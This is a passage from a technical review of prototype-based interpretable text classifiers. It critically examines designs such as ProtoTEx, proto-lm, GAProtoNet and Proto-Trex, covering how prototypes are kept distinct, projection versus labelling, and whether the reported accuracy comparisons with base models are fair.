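The algebra of the prototype layer gives this argument only limited support. It would hold for cosine similarity, where each similarity is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the normalised embedding, so after 1,024 independent prototypes every further similarity is a combination of earlier ones. But a two-class classifier would then need no more than two prototypes, and accuracy should level off long before 1,000. With inverted distances, each new prototype adds a new bump to the score, even after the first 1,024.

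If the explanation is right, repeating the experiment with the smaller BERT should show accuracy leveling off near 768 prototypes. Xie and colleagues report the experiment only for RoBERTa-large. They tried 800, 1,000 and 1,200 prototypes but nothing in between, so the match with 1,024 is approximate. The limit may instead come from the data, if a thousand prototypes already cover the kinds of text in it.

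A thousand prototypes also make the explanation much harder to use. In tests with people, Xie and colleagues showed the five prototypes most similar to the input. Suppose each class has 500 prototypes with equal weights, five at distance 1 from the text and 495 at distance 3. If similarity is 1 divided by distance, the five nearest add 5 to the class score and the rest add 165, so the user sees five good matches that account for 3% of the score. A similarity that falls off faster, such as exp(−d²), would give the nearest prototypes a larger share, but Xie and colleagues specify only that they invert the distance.

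The examples are also sometimes short. One dataset of film reviews includes fragments as well as full sentences. For the review "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002", the matches included "utterly absorbing" and "of masterpiece". Both are favourable, but a user learns little else from them. A user could read ten prototypes in a minute and see roughly what the classifier can compare a text with, but would not read 1,400 film reviews for that purpose.

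### GAProtoNet: attention instead of distance

Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, suspected that earlier designs lost accuracy because the output layer received only a list of distances. Their network passes it vectors instead. The network has 20 prototypes and uses DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), XLNet or RoBERTa-large as the encoder.

The comparison works like the attention inside a transformer. One learned matrix transforms the embedding and another transforms every prototype. The network takes the dot product of the transformed embedding with each transformed prototype, scales it, and maps it to a value between 0 and 1, the attention score. It drops prototypes that score below a threshold and rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1. It then sums the remaining transformed prototypes, weighted by their rescaled scores. Four sets of matrices, called heads, do this in parallel,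 and the output layer receives the four sums concatenated. Wen and colleagues call the result a graph whose edges connect the text to its active prototypes.

For example, suppose three prototypes have attention scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The third drops out, and the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. If their transformed vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is:

0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 0.4)

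If the output layer is linear and its weights for "positive" are (2, −1), the first prototype contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the positive score and the second contributes 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, for a total of 0.8.

The transformed prototypes are the same for every text, so the text influences the sum only through the attention scores. Each prototype's contribution is therefore still a similarity multiplied by a fixed weight. With 20 prototypes and four heads there are 80 scores, of which at most 76 can vary freely because each head's scores add up to 1. The output layer receives more information than 20 distances would provide, but the extra information comes from the four learned comparisons per prototype, not from passing on vectors.

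In the earlier designs, a text identical to a prototype has the highest possible similarity to it. This may not hold in GAProtoNet, because its attention mechanism uses separate matrices to transform the text and the prototype before comparing them. If one matrix left vectors unchanged and the other reversed their direction, a text identical to the prototype would get a very low score. Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but the design doesn't guarantee that a text with high attention to a prototype resembles it. Wen and colleagues illustrate each prototype with the training text most similar to it before the transformation, so the examples shown to the user are chosen by a different comparison from the one the network uses.

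Wen and colleagues' main example is a favourable Yelp review of a cheap, crowded diner with huge portions and a long wait. Eleven of the 20 prototypes were active. They interpret the first head as responding to service and price, the second to service, the third to food and the fourth to waiting time. The interpretation of the fourth head is convincing because all four of its active prototypes mention a wait. Only three of the second head's six active prototypes mention service, and the review doesn't mention it either. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that the reviewer liked the service. A simpler possibility is that the head does not represent service.

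Four of the eleven active prototypes are complaints, including "Horrible experience!" and one about a party that left after an hour. The explanation marks them as active but does not show whether they raised or lowered the positive score. Attention measures only how much a prototype counts, while the direction of its effect depends on the output layer, as the example with the weights (1, −1) shows. A complete explanation would also have to include each prototype's contribution to the score.

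Wen and colleagues do not assign prototypes to classes. They add R₁ to the loss, along with a reward for a large average distance between prototypes. On Yelp, eight of the 20 prototypes were favourable reviews, and the other twelve were complaints or lukewarm. They write that they put the prototype layer on top of a fine-tuned model, but it is unclear whether they kept training the encoder. They could fit only four texts at a time into their graphics card's memory, which suggests that they did, since a frozen encoder would have needed much less.

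### Two later designs

*A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (Wen and Rezapour, 2025) compares a whole comment, joined to the post it answers, with 20 prototypes per class. Apart from a tiny constant, the similarity is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. The prototypes start at the centres of k-means clusters within each class, which places them among real texts before training.

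A second part of the network checks for conflicting sentiments. In "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!", the word "great" is positive, but the rest is not. Wen and Rezapour separate the sentiment words from the remaining text, embed both with a sentiment model, and compare them with positive and negative sentiment prototypes. An additional loss term trains the network to give the two pieces of text different sentiments when the comment is sarcastic and similar ones when it is not. If a comment contains no sentiment words, the program substitutes a fixed, mildly positive phrase, so some of the similarities are computed from words the commenter never wrote.

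The newest design, *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026), has a different aim, detecting text written by language models. It fine-tunes a version of RoBERTa together with eight prototypes for human writing and eight for machine writing. It averages a text's token vectors and compares the average with each prototype by cosine similarity. Instead of using a linear layer, it takes the highest similarity to any human prototype, subtracts the highest similarity to any machine prototype, and compares the result with a threshold. If those similarities are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is −0.09, and with a threshold of zero the text is classified as machine-written.

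Two prototypes and the threshold fully explain this decision, because the other 14 prototypes have no effect on it. Taking the maximum also allows a boundary made of several flat pieces, so additional prototypes could help, but in practice they helped very little. On a test with mixed topics and generators, the average of the detection rates for human and machine texts was 94.5% with one prototype per class, 95.1% with eight and 94.4% with 32. The encoder evidently separates the classes well enough that one prototype per class is sufficient.

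Other recent designs compare smaller units. *Learning to Explain* (2025) matches each sentence of a text with prototypes and adds up the sentences' predictions, and *ProtoSiTex* (2025) works with parts of sentences.

### Duplicate prototypes and their remedies

Two prototypes with the same vector have the same similarity to every text, so the second adds nothing to the explanation. Das and colleagues had this problem with ProtoTEx. Before normalisation, the lists of the five training sentences nearest to each prototype overlapped heavily. R₁ permits this because all the prototypes can satisfy it by moving close to the same sentence.

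Instance normalisation helps by making closeness relative. The table shows invented squared distances between three texts and three prototypes, with the normalised values after the arrows.

| | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 → −1.41 | 2 → 0.71 | 2 → 0.71 |
| Text B | 8 → 0.71 | 5 → −1.41 | 8 → 0.71 |
| Text C | 8 → 0.71 | 8 → 0.71 | 5 → −1.41 |

Text A is the nearest text to all three prototypes by plain distance. After normalisation, prototype 2 has its lowest value for text B and prototype 3 has its lowest for text C, because each of these prototypes is closer to its text than the other prototypes are. Das and colleagues compute R₁ from the normalised values, so training pulls the three prototypes towards three different texts.

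With normalisation, the number of different sentences in the lists rose from 17 to 88, and almost all of them appeared in only one list. Some of this increase may come from the way of counting. In the table, normalising the values gives each prototype its own nearest text, even though no prototype has moved. Das and colleagues do not say whether they used plain or normalised distances to find the nearest sentences. If they used normalised distances, the lists would have become more varied even if the prototypes had not changed.

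Xie and colleagues rely on K, the number of prototypes that each text pulls closer and pushes away. They argue that pulling the furthest prototypes of the text's own class keeps the prototypes diverse without a separate loss term. A small example suggests the opposite. Two texts of one class are at 0 and 10 on a line, and the class has two prototypes. If the prototypes are also at 0 and 10, each text's furthest prototype is at a squared distance of 100. If both prototypes are at 5, that distance falls to 25, so the loss is lower when the prototypes coincide.

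The same holds for every K. Let z̄ be the average of the class's embeddings, n the number of its prototypes, and Dᵢ the average squared distance from text i to its K furthest prototypes. Then:

Σᵢ Dᵢ ≥ (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖² ≥ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

The first step holds because the K furthest prototypes are at least as far away on average as the full set of n. The second holds because the average minimises the total squared distance. Both sides are equal when every prototype is at z̄. For fixed embeddings, the term is therefore lowest when all the prototypes of a class are in the same place. By contrast, Clst pulls only the nearest prototype, so it rewards prototypes that spread out over different groups of texts.

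Something else must keep the prototypes in proto-lm apart, probably their random starting positions and the cross-entropy loss. This fits the finding that fewer prototypes stay distinct as K grows.

The remaining designs use explicit loss terms to keep prototypes apart. Like Sourati and colleagues, Wen and colleagues reward a large average distance between prototypes, which barely discourages a single pair of duplicates. Wen and Rezapour instead penalize every pair whose cosine similarity exceeds a limit, which discourages each pair of duplicates directly.

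Wen and colleagues varied the number of prototypes in GAProtoNet from 10 to 40 and found that 90% to 95% of them had a nearest training text that no other prototype shared. Both this percentage and accuracy fell when the number rose from 20 to 40, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the loss of distinct prototypes reduced accuracy. But the network with 40 prototypes still had at least 36 distinct ones, more than a network with 20 can have, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause.

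Distinct texts can also have the same message. All five negative prototypes that Friedrich and colleagues list for Yelp complain about service: rude staff, terrible delivery, a late table, unhelpful staff, and a business that treats customers as a nuisance. These are five distinct prototypes by the usual count. But a user who wants to know why the network classified a review about cold food as negative would find only one that also criticises the food, the complaint about delivery.

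Han and colleagues address this by first removing the average direction of a class's embeddings from every text and prototype. The remainder describes how a text differs from the typical member of its class. Their loss term then pulls each prototype towards the average remainder of the texts assigned to it and away from the remainders of the other prototypes.

To test the result, they checked how well a text's nearest prototype predicts features of its style, such as use of the first person. Knowing the prototype reduced the prediction error by 20% with this loss term and by less than 1% without it. The average detection rate was 95.1% with the term, 94.8% without it, and 94.6% when they replaced it with a simple penalty that pushes prototypes apart. The differences are small, but they suggest that separating the prototypes has little benefit by itself.

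### The designs side by side

| Design | Encoder | Frozen or trained | Pooling | Similarity | Prototypes | How a prototype gets its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues | BART-large encoder (also usable with BERT) | Trained, alternating with the prototypes | End-of-text token | Squared distance, normalised | 20, one of them negative | Nearest training texts |
| Proto-Trex, whole-text version, Friedrich and colleagues | SBERT or CLIP | Almost certainly frozen | Part of the encoder | Cosine | 10 | Nearest training text replaces the vector |
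| proto-lm, Xie and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa or BART | Unclear, probably trained | Learned weighted sum | Inverted distance | 100 to 1,400 in most tests | Nearest training text of the same class |
| GAProtoNet, Wen and colleagues | DistilBERT, XLNet or RoBERTa-large | Unclear, probably trained | Probably the classification token | Attention score, four heads | 20 | Most similar training text |
| Sarcasm detector, Wen and Rezapour | SBERT or RoBERTa, plus a sentiment model | Unclear | One vector per comment | exp(−d²/σ²) | 20 per class | Nearest training text replaces the vector |
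| MD-ProTector, Han and colleagues | SimCSE-RoBERTa | Trained | Average | Cosine, best match per class | 8 per class | Statistics on the texts assigned to it |

The last column matters most to a user. Han and colleagues describe a prototype by its whole group of texts. In one prototype of the human class, 93% of the assigned texts were Yelp reviews, and nearly all used the first person. This tells a user more than a single text could, but it describes a genre, and a prototype of the machine class also consists mostly of Yelp reviews. The description doesn't show what distinguishes human from machine reviews, because that information remains in the embeddings.

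The other designs show individual texts. Friedrich and colleagues, like Wen and Rezapour, move each prototype onto the embedding of a real text, so the displayed text is exactly what the network compares with the input. ProtoTEx, proto-lm and GAProtoNet leave each prototype vector where training put it, so the displayed text is only the closest one available. Proto-lm searches for that text only within the prototype's own class, so if a positive prototype lay right next to a negative review, the user would still see a positive one.

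## When a training text stands in for a learned vector

A prototype is a learned vector with no text attached. Training can leave it anywhere in the embedding space, but texts occupy only separate points there, because even the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Almost no vector between those points is the embedding of a text.

The encoder also only turns text into vectors, so turning a vector into text would need a decoder, like the one used to draw the digit prototypes. A text decoder could produce a sentence for any vector, but encoding that sentence might not give the same vector. The sentence would be another approximation, and it would come from a second opaque network. Ming and Qu decided against a decoder because its output may not be a meaningful sequence and training it takes a lot of computation. In 2023, Xie and colleagues still called the interpretation of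 learned text prototypes an open research area.

### Projection and nearest-example labelling

The two usual remedies begin with the same search. For each prototype pⱼ, find the training text whose embedding is nearest:

i* = argminᵢ ‖zᵢ − pⱼ‖

Nearest-example labelling displays text i* as the meaning of the prototype and leaves pⱼ where it was. Projection displays the same text but also overwrites the vector:

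pⱼ ← zᵢ*

Labelling a prototype with a training text leaves the learned vector in place, so no prediction changes. Projection replaces the vector with the text's embedding. This produces a different classifier, in which an input's similarity to the prototype is exactly its similarity to the displayed text.

The names in the literature are unreliable. Xie and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both call their step projection, but their formulas only label each prototype with a text.

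| Design | Remedy | When |
|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet, Ming and Qu | Projection | Every four epochs (passes through the training data) |
| ProtoPNet (images), Chen and colleagues | Projection, same class only | After training the encoder and prototypes, before adjusting the last layer |
| Proto-Trex, whole-text version, Friedrich and colleagues | Projection | Before the final training of the linear layer |
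| ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues | Labelling | After training |
| proto-lm, Xie and colleagues | Labelling, same class only | After training |
| GAProtoNet, Wen and colleagues | Labelling | After training |

A prototype exactly matches the embedding of its displayed text only if the last projection comes after the last change to the encoder. A later encoder update moves the text's embedding but leaves the stored copy unchanged, and further training can move the prototype too. Proto-Trex and ProtoPNet meet this condition because they train only the final layer after the last projection.

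When a user has written or edited a prototype, Ming and Qu recompute its vector from the text with the current encoder at every training step, so the vector always matches the text. They can also project a prototype onto part of a training text, leaving out less important words. This cut the average prototype on Yelp from 20.1 to 15.1 words without a significant difference in accuracy. The vector still matches the displayed words exactly, although nobody wrote the text in that shortened form.

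When two prototypes share a nearest neighbour, projection makes their vectors equal. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) describes an image network that projects its prototypes every five epochs and allows several to share the same training patch.

### How projection changes a prediction

Suppose all embeddings lie on a line. Two positive training reviews are at 0 and 4, and the learned positive prototype is between them, at 1.9. The negative prototype is at 7, the same position as a negative training review. The classifier picks the class of the nearer prototype, so the boundary is halfway between the two prototypes, at 4.45. A new review at 4.2 is 2.3 from the positive prototype and 2.8 from the negative one, so the classifier labels it positive.

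The positive prototype is at 1.9, and the nearest training review is at 0. Projection moves the prototype to 0, which lowers the boundary to 3.5. The new review is now 4.2 from the positive prototype, so its label changes to negative. The positive training review at 4 is now misclassified as negative too.

If training had left the prototype at 2.1 instead, projection would have moved it to 4 and the boundary to 5.5, and both reviews would have kept their positive labels. So a difference of 0.2 in the trained prototype shifts the boundary by 2 after projection.

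Retraining the linear layer can repair the damage in this example. With squared distances and weights of −0.33 for the positive prototype and −1 for the negative one, the boundary between them returns to 4.45. But retraining adjusts only one weight per prototype, which leaves much less freedom than before projection, when every number in every prototype vector could change.

### The cost in Proto-Trex

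Friedrich and colleagues measured how much accuracy their whole-text version loses when training texts replace the learned vectors, using restaurant reviews, film reviews, and toxic and non-toxic online comments. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50. Each figure is the mean of five runs, with its confidence interval.

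| Encoder and data | Before projection | After projection | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp | 94.13 ± 0.15 | 93.59 ± 0.16 | 0.54 |
| SBERT, film reviews | 83.23 ± 0.05 | 80.05 ± 0.26 | 3.18 |
| SBERT, toxicity | 83.11 ± 0.19 | 73.19 ± 0.71 | 9.92 |
| CLIP, Yelp | 93.41 ± 0.08 | 87.16 ± 1.56 | 6.25 |
| CLIP, film reviews | 73.62 ± 0.20 | 63.52 ± 0.66 | 10.10 |
| CLIP, toxicity | 80.74 ± 0.01 | 67.75 ± 2.10 | 12.99 |

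The SBERT figures after projection come from the paper's main results. The CLIP figures in the main results are identical to those for projected prototypes in the before-and-after comparison, so the main results evidently all describe projected networks.

SBERT on Yelp lost almost nothing from projection, but CLIP's margin over guessing on film reviews fell from 23.6 points to 13.5, a drop of more than 40%. Before projection, all six networks were within two points of their base models, and in five of the six, projection caused most of the total loss.

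Results also vary more between runs after projection. For CLIP on Yelp, the interval grew from 0.08 to 1.56. This would be expected if small differences between runs cause a prototype to be projected onto different texts, as in the example with 1.9 and 2.1.

These losses remain even though Friedrich and colleagues retrain the linear layer after projecting. The algebra of the cosine head suggests why. With two classes, the difference between the scores is v·ẑ, where ẑ is the normalised embedding and

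v = c₁p̂₁ + c₂p̂₂ + … + c₁₀p̂₁₀

Here p̂ⱼ is a normalised prototype and cⱼ is the difference between its weights for the two classes. Training can turn v in any direction before projection, but afterwards v must be a weighted sum of ten text embeddings, and retraining can change only the weights. If no such sum points in a direction that separates toxic from harmless comments well, accuracy falls.

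By this argument, projection should lower accuracy less when there are more prototypes. If there were as many prototype texts as the embedding has dimensions, and their embeddings were linearly independent, v could again point in any direction and projection would not have to lower accuracy at all. Friedrich and colleagues used ten prototypes in every experiment, so their figures probably overstate the loss for a network with hundreds.

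Fine-tuning the encoder should also help, because the embeddings can then adapt to the projected prototypes. ProSeNet trained its encoder between projections and started with at least 100 prototypes. On Yelp, it stayed within 0.2 points of the same encoder without prototypes. ProSeNet differs from Proto-Trex in too many other ways to tell whether training the encoder or using more prototypes matters more.

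CLIP's larger losses may come from its pretraining, which matched captions with images. A favourable and an unfavourable review of the same dish would match much the same picture, so sentiment may account for only a small part of each embedding. A trained prototype can exaggerate that part, but the embedding of a real review also encodes the review's subject matter. Friedrich and colleagues do not test this explanation.

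### When projection is guaranteed to be harmless

Chen and colleagues proved a condition under which projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. It applies to their similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance from the input to the prototype before projection. Let s be the distance that the prototype moves. For a network that compares whole texts, the theorem requires some number δ between 0 and 1 such that:

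- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others;
- for every prototype of the correct class, d ≤ √(1 − δ) and s ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1)d;
- for every prototype of another class, s ≤ θd − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).

Projection can then lower the score of the correct class, or raise that of any other class, by at most

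Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same. For images, the patch nearest to each prototype must also remain the nearest after projection.

With δ = 0.5, every prototype of the correct class must be within 0.71 of the input and may move by at most 22% of its distance from the input. Prototypes of other classes may move by at most about 18%. The distance requirement alone is hard to meet when a class has diverse prototypes. A complaint about cold food would have to be close to all the negative prototypes, including the ones about rude staff and late tables.

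Chen and colleagues summarise the theorem as covering predictions made "with some confidence", which understates the condition. Since (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, the required margin exceeds 2m′ log 2, however little the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, as in their bird network, this lower bound is 13.9, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one between the two leading classes. With five per class it is 6.9, or about a thousand to one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many predictions that don't meet it will also stay the same. Still, the theorem gives little assurance about borderline predictions, which are most at risk.

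For the cosine head, a more useful bound follows from the formula for v. If projection moves each normalised prototype from p̂ⱼ to p̂ⱼ′, the score difference for any text changes by at most

Σⱼ |cⱼ| ‖p̂ⱼ′ − p̂ⱼ‖

A prediction whose score difference exceeds this bound cannot change before the linear layer is retrained. If ten prototypes have |cⱼ| = 3 and each moves by 0.1, the bound is 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to one. The bound shrinks to zero as the movements do, unlike Chen and colleagues' margin.

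### The gap that labelling leaves

Labelling keeps the accuracy that projection may lose, but it makes the explanation inaccurate. In the example on the line, the user would see the review at 0 as the reason for the positive label. The network used the new review's distance to the learned vector, which is 2.3, but the displayed review is 4.2 away. If the network had used 4.2, it would have labelled the new review negative.

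The Proto-Trex figures show how large this gap can be. A labelled version with CLIP would keep its 80.74% accuracy on toxic comments and show users ten comments as its prototypes. When those comments replace the learned prototypes, accuracy falls to 67.75%, even with a retrained linear layer. A designer therefore has to choose between a less accurate classifier that shows its prototypes exactly and a more accurate one whose display is partly wrong.

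The simplest measure of the gap is the distance from each prototype to its displayed text. This distance is meaningful only relative to another, such as the typical distance between a training text and its nearest neighbour, because rescaling the whole space changes every distance. If a prototype is ten times farther from its text than neighbouring texts are from each other, the text is a poor label.

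A more direct test is to replace every prototype with the embedding of its displayed text, keep the weights fixed, and count how many predictions change. To check a single explanation, the designer can print next to each displayed text both the similarity the network used and the similarity between the input and that text. Both tests need only embeddings the designer already has.

Published measurements of the gap are rare. Xie and colleagues report the average normalised distance between prototypes and their displayed texts on two datasets. Proto-lm's prototypes were much closer to their texts than prototypes trained with the loss of Chen and colleagues, and about as close as those trained with the ProtoTEx procedure. These averages are useful for comparing training methods, but not for working out how many decisions depend on the gap. Das and colleagues count how many different training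 sentences lie nearest to their prototypes, which measures variety rather than closeness. Wen and colleagues include a term, R₁, in the loss to keep each prototype near a text, but users cannot tell from this penalty how much of the gap remains after training.

### Between the two remedies

Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, gradually move prototypes towards real sentences. Their network, ProtoLens, matches prototypes with short spans of a text. At a training epoch, it finds the three candidate sentences most similar to each prototype and averages their embeddings. It then moves the prototype towards that average by roughly a fixed step, or all the way if the distance is less than one step.

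This alignment raised accuracy on all five review datasets, by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points compared with the same network without it. The rest of the network keeps learning while the prototypes move, so it can adjust, whereas after a single late projection only the linear layer can compensate. The prototypes still do not match sentences exactly, because the average of three embeddings is generally not the embedding of any sentence. ProtoLens displays all three sentences. For one prototype, they are complaints about horror films that fail to frighten or are simply bad, and their common subject is much easier to see than it would be from one of them.

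*Learning to Explain* has a similar gap from the start. Its prototypes begin as the centres of clusters of sentence embeddings, and each is labelled with the nearest sentence. The designer can then keep the prototypes fixed or train them further. Further training can make the original labels outdated.

A more recent alternative is to describe a prototype in new words. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) uses prototypes to predict the next token, and has Claude Sonnet 4 write a short name and description for each one, based mainly on the tokens the prototype favours and summaries of contexts that activate it strongly. Such a description can cover a pattern that no single example makes clear, but it no longer corresponds to any one vector, so distance cannot measure its error. One would have to test whether people can use it to predict when the prototype activates. The paper presents the descriptions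 only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour.

### Why word-level prototypes keep their vectors

Friedrich and colleagues project only the prototypes that represent whole texts. They use labelling instead in their word-level version, where each prototype represents a group of words (four in the examples they show). They found projection unsuitable for this version because the word vectors are highly contextualised, and they report that it carried the greatest risk of a badly placed prototype and therefore of lower accuracy. They give no before-and-after figures for the word-level version.

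Projection would also achieve less for groups of words. Because of self-attention, the vectors for "great service" in a glowing review differ from those for the same words in a sarcastic one. A prototype projected onto one of these groups would equal the vectors of those words in that review, but a user who saw only the words would be missing the context that helped produce the vectors.

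## Accuracy compared with the base model

Das and colleagues conclude that ProtoTEx's explanations do not reduce accuracy, and Xie and colleagues consider their results proof that proto-lm involves no trade-off. Researchers make similar claims about most later designs. Each claim is based on comparing a prototype classifier with a base model, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the two.

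### What a fair comparison requires

To measure the effect of the prototype layer, a comparison has to change the head and leave everything else alone. In practice this means five things:

- Both classifiers use the same encoder. On the IMDb film reviews, the base models of Wen and colleagues range from 92.91% with DistilBERT to 96.38% with RoBERTa-large, a bigger gap than most prototype layers cause.
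- Training updates the same layers in both. A fine-tuned encoder with prototypes will usually beat a frozen one without them, whatever the prototypes contribute.
- Both get equal tuning. A researcher who tries fifty settings for the prototype version and one for the base model will probably find an advantage even if none exists.
- The scores are averages over several runs, because accuracy varies with the random starting weights.
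- The accuracy is that of the classifier whose explanations users see. Projection can cost up to 13 points, so a score from before projection doesn't count.

Small differences in accuracy are harder to detect on a small test set. If a classifier gets a share p of n texts right, the standard error of p from sampling the texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 96% on IMDb's 25,000 test reviews, that is 0.12 percentage points. RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, has only 277 validation pairs, so the standard error at 76% accuracy is 2.6 points. A one-point gap that would be meaningful on IMDb could therefore easily be due to chance on RTE.

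A prototype model and its base model can be equally accurate and still make different decisions. Two classifiers that each get 96% of a set of reviews right can disagree on up to 8% of them. A prototype explanation therefore doesn't explain the base model, even if the two models have the same accuracy.

A comparison that meets all five conditions can still mislead a developer. If both versions have a frozen encoder, the result isolates the effect of the prototypes, but the developer's real alternative is a fine-tuned encoder, which may be far more accurate than either version.

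### A well-matched pair on propaganda detection

ProtoTEx nearly meets the conditions. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the BART-large encoder with and without prototypes, using the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. The table gives F1 for the propaganda class and macro-F1, the average over both classes.

| Classifier | F1, propaganda | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
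| BERT-large, ordinary output layer | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large, ordinary output layer | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours on BART-large embeddings | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| ProtoTEx, simple version | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx without normalisation | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The paper gives one score per classifier and mentions no repeated runs. It reports a significance test for BART's lead over BERT, but none for ProtoTEx against BART. With about 4,250 test sentences, the standard error of each score is a little under 0.01, so the result rules out a large loss but not one of 0.01 or 0.02.

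The nearest-neighbour classifier is a useful reference point because it also classifies a text by comparing it with training texts, but without learned vectors. It scored 0.08 less than ProtoTEx. It is unclear whether its encoder was fine-tuned, and a frozen encoder could explain much of the gap.

The lower rows show how much the results depend on training. Normalising the distances raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.75. This doesn't let the head draw any new boundary, so the gain must come from easier or better-directed training. The simple version barely beat random guessing on propaganda. With the same encoder and nearly the same head, results ranged from well below the base model to level with it.

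### Baselines taken from other papers

Xie and colleagues report results for proto-lm on seven tasks with up to five encoders. Outside RTE, proto-lm differs from the base model by less than one point in 25 of 27 comparisons. The two most instructive tasks are RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs, and MNLI, a similar task with about 393,000.

| Encoder | MNLI, proto-lm | MNLI, base model | RTE, proto-lm | RTE, base model |
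|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.0 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| BERT-large | 86.3 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.9 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| BART-large | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 87.0 |

With every encoder, proto-lm scores lower than the base model on MNLI and higher on RTE. Longer training and a wide hyperparameter search help most on small datasets such as RTE, and they are a simpler explanation for the gain than the prototypes, although prototypes might help when training data is scarce. Xie and colleagues trained proto-lm for up to 40 passes through the training data and tried seven numbers of prototypes, seven values of K and several balances between the loss terms. They reran the base models only for WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, and copied the other baselines from the papers that introduced the encoders. BERT's RTE scores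 come from Devlin and colleagues, who trained it for three passes and evaluated it on a hidden test set.

The Proto-lm paper's own scores probably come from validation data, which was also used for tuning. The base model, RoBERTa-base, scored 56.3% on WNLI, which matches 40 correct answers out of the 71 validation examples. Always choosing the more common answer would give the same score. Proto-lm also scored 56.3%, which shows only that neither classifier had learned the task.

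Each average comes with a standard deviation over five runs, such as 68.1 ± 0.01 for BERT-base on RTE. The 0.01 can't be in percentage points, because changing one answer among RTE's 277 pairs moves the accuracy by 0.36 points. If the deviations are fractions of 1, they equal one to six percentage points, which is more than nearly all the accuracy gaps on tasks other than RTE.

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues test proto-lm on two biomedical datasets, with two encoders each. It did worse than the base model in three of the four comparisons, though they call the results competitive. On abstracts about cancer, proto-lm gained 0.8 points of F1 with one encoder and lost 2.3 with the other. On rating sentence similarity, its squared error was higher with both encoders (1.32 against 1.14 with one of them).

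The MNLI results are the most reliable evidence, since luck and tuning matter less with so much data. They suggest that proto-lm lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point, and by up to nine tenths with BART.

### Baselines that are too weak

The word-level version of Proto-Trex with BERT gained 14 points on film reviews, the largest gain for any prototype layer discussed here. Friedrich and colleagues ran both the base model and Proto-Trex five times. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, first for the base model and then for Proto-Trex. GPT-2, a text-generating model, serves as an encoder here.

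| Encoder | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 89.41 → 92.10 | 61.45 → 75.51 | 76.88 → 79.35 |
| DistilBERT, word-level | 92.91 → 92.71 | 79.62 → 78.64 | 81.57 → 83.39 |
| GPT-2, word-level | 93.78 → 95.32 | 87.05 → 84.57 | 81.56 → 84.14 |
| SBERT, whole-text | 94.92 → 93.59 | 84.56 → 80.05 | 84.40 → 73.19 |

The gain for BERT is far larger than the variation between runs, but the baseline of 61.45 is suspiciously low, since guessing scores 50 and the smaller DistilBERT scored 18 points higher on the same reviews. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the fine-tuned BERT-large in Xie and colleagues' table is 94.9% accurate.

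The low score is further evidence that the encoder was frozen, since a fine-tuned BERT would be unlikely to do so badly. The head can't explain the score, because Friedrich and colleagues gave the base model two non-linear layers, which are more flexible than the single linear layer in Proto-Trex. More likely, the vector that reached the head contained little information about sentiment. If it was the classification token's vector, a low score is what we would expect from Devlin and colleagues' warning about that token.

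The word-level prototype layer doesn't have this problem because it compares prototypes with groups of individual token vectors. It can respond to a word such as "dull" even if the pooled vector barely reflects it. Most of the 14 points may therefore come from access to the tokens rather than from the prototypes. A base model that averages the token vectors, or attends to them, would be a fairer comparison.

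With DistilBERT and GPT-2, accuracy is sometimes slightly higher than the base model's and sometimes slightly lower. The whole-text version with SBERT lost accuracy on all three datasets, mainly because of the projection.

In *ProtoLens*, Wei and Zhu (2025) likewise claim to outperform models that are not interpretable, but the figures in their 2024 preprint suggest another weak baseline. On IMDb, MPNet, a transformer encoder about the size of the smaller BERT, scored 84.6%, while a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 87.7%. ProtoLens scored 90.3%, more than both but less than the 92.91% that Wen and colleagues report for an ordinary DistilBERT.

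| Dataset | MPNet | ProtoLens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 84.6 | 90.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon | 89.9 | 93.7 | 3.8 |
| Steam | 91.3 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Yelp | 95.0 | 96.2 | 1.2 |
| Hotel | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.2 |

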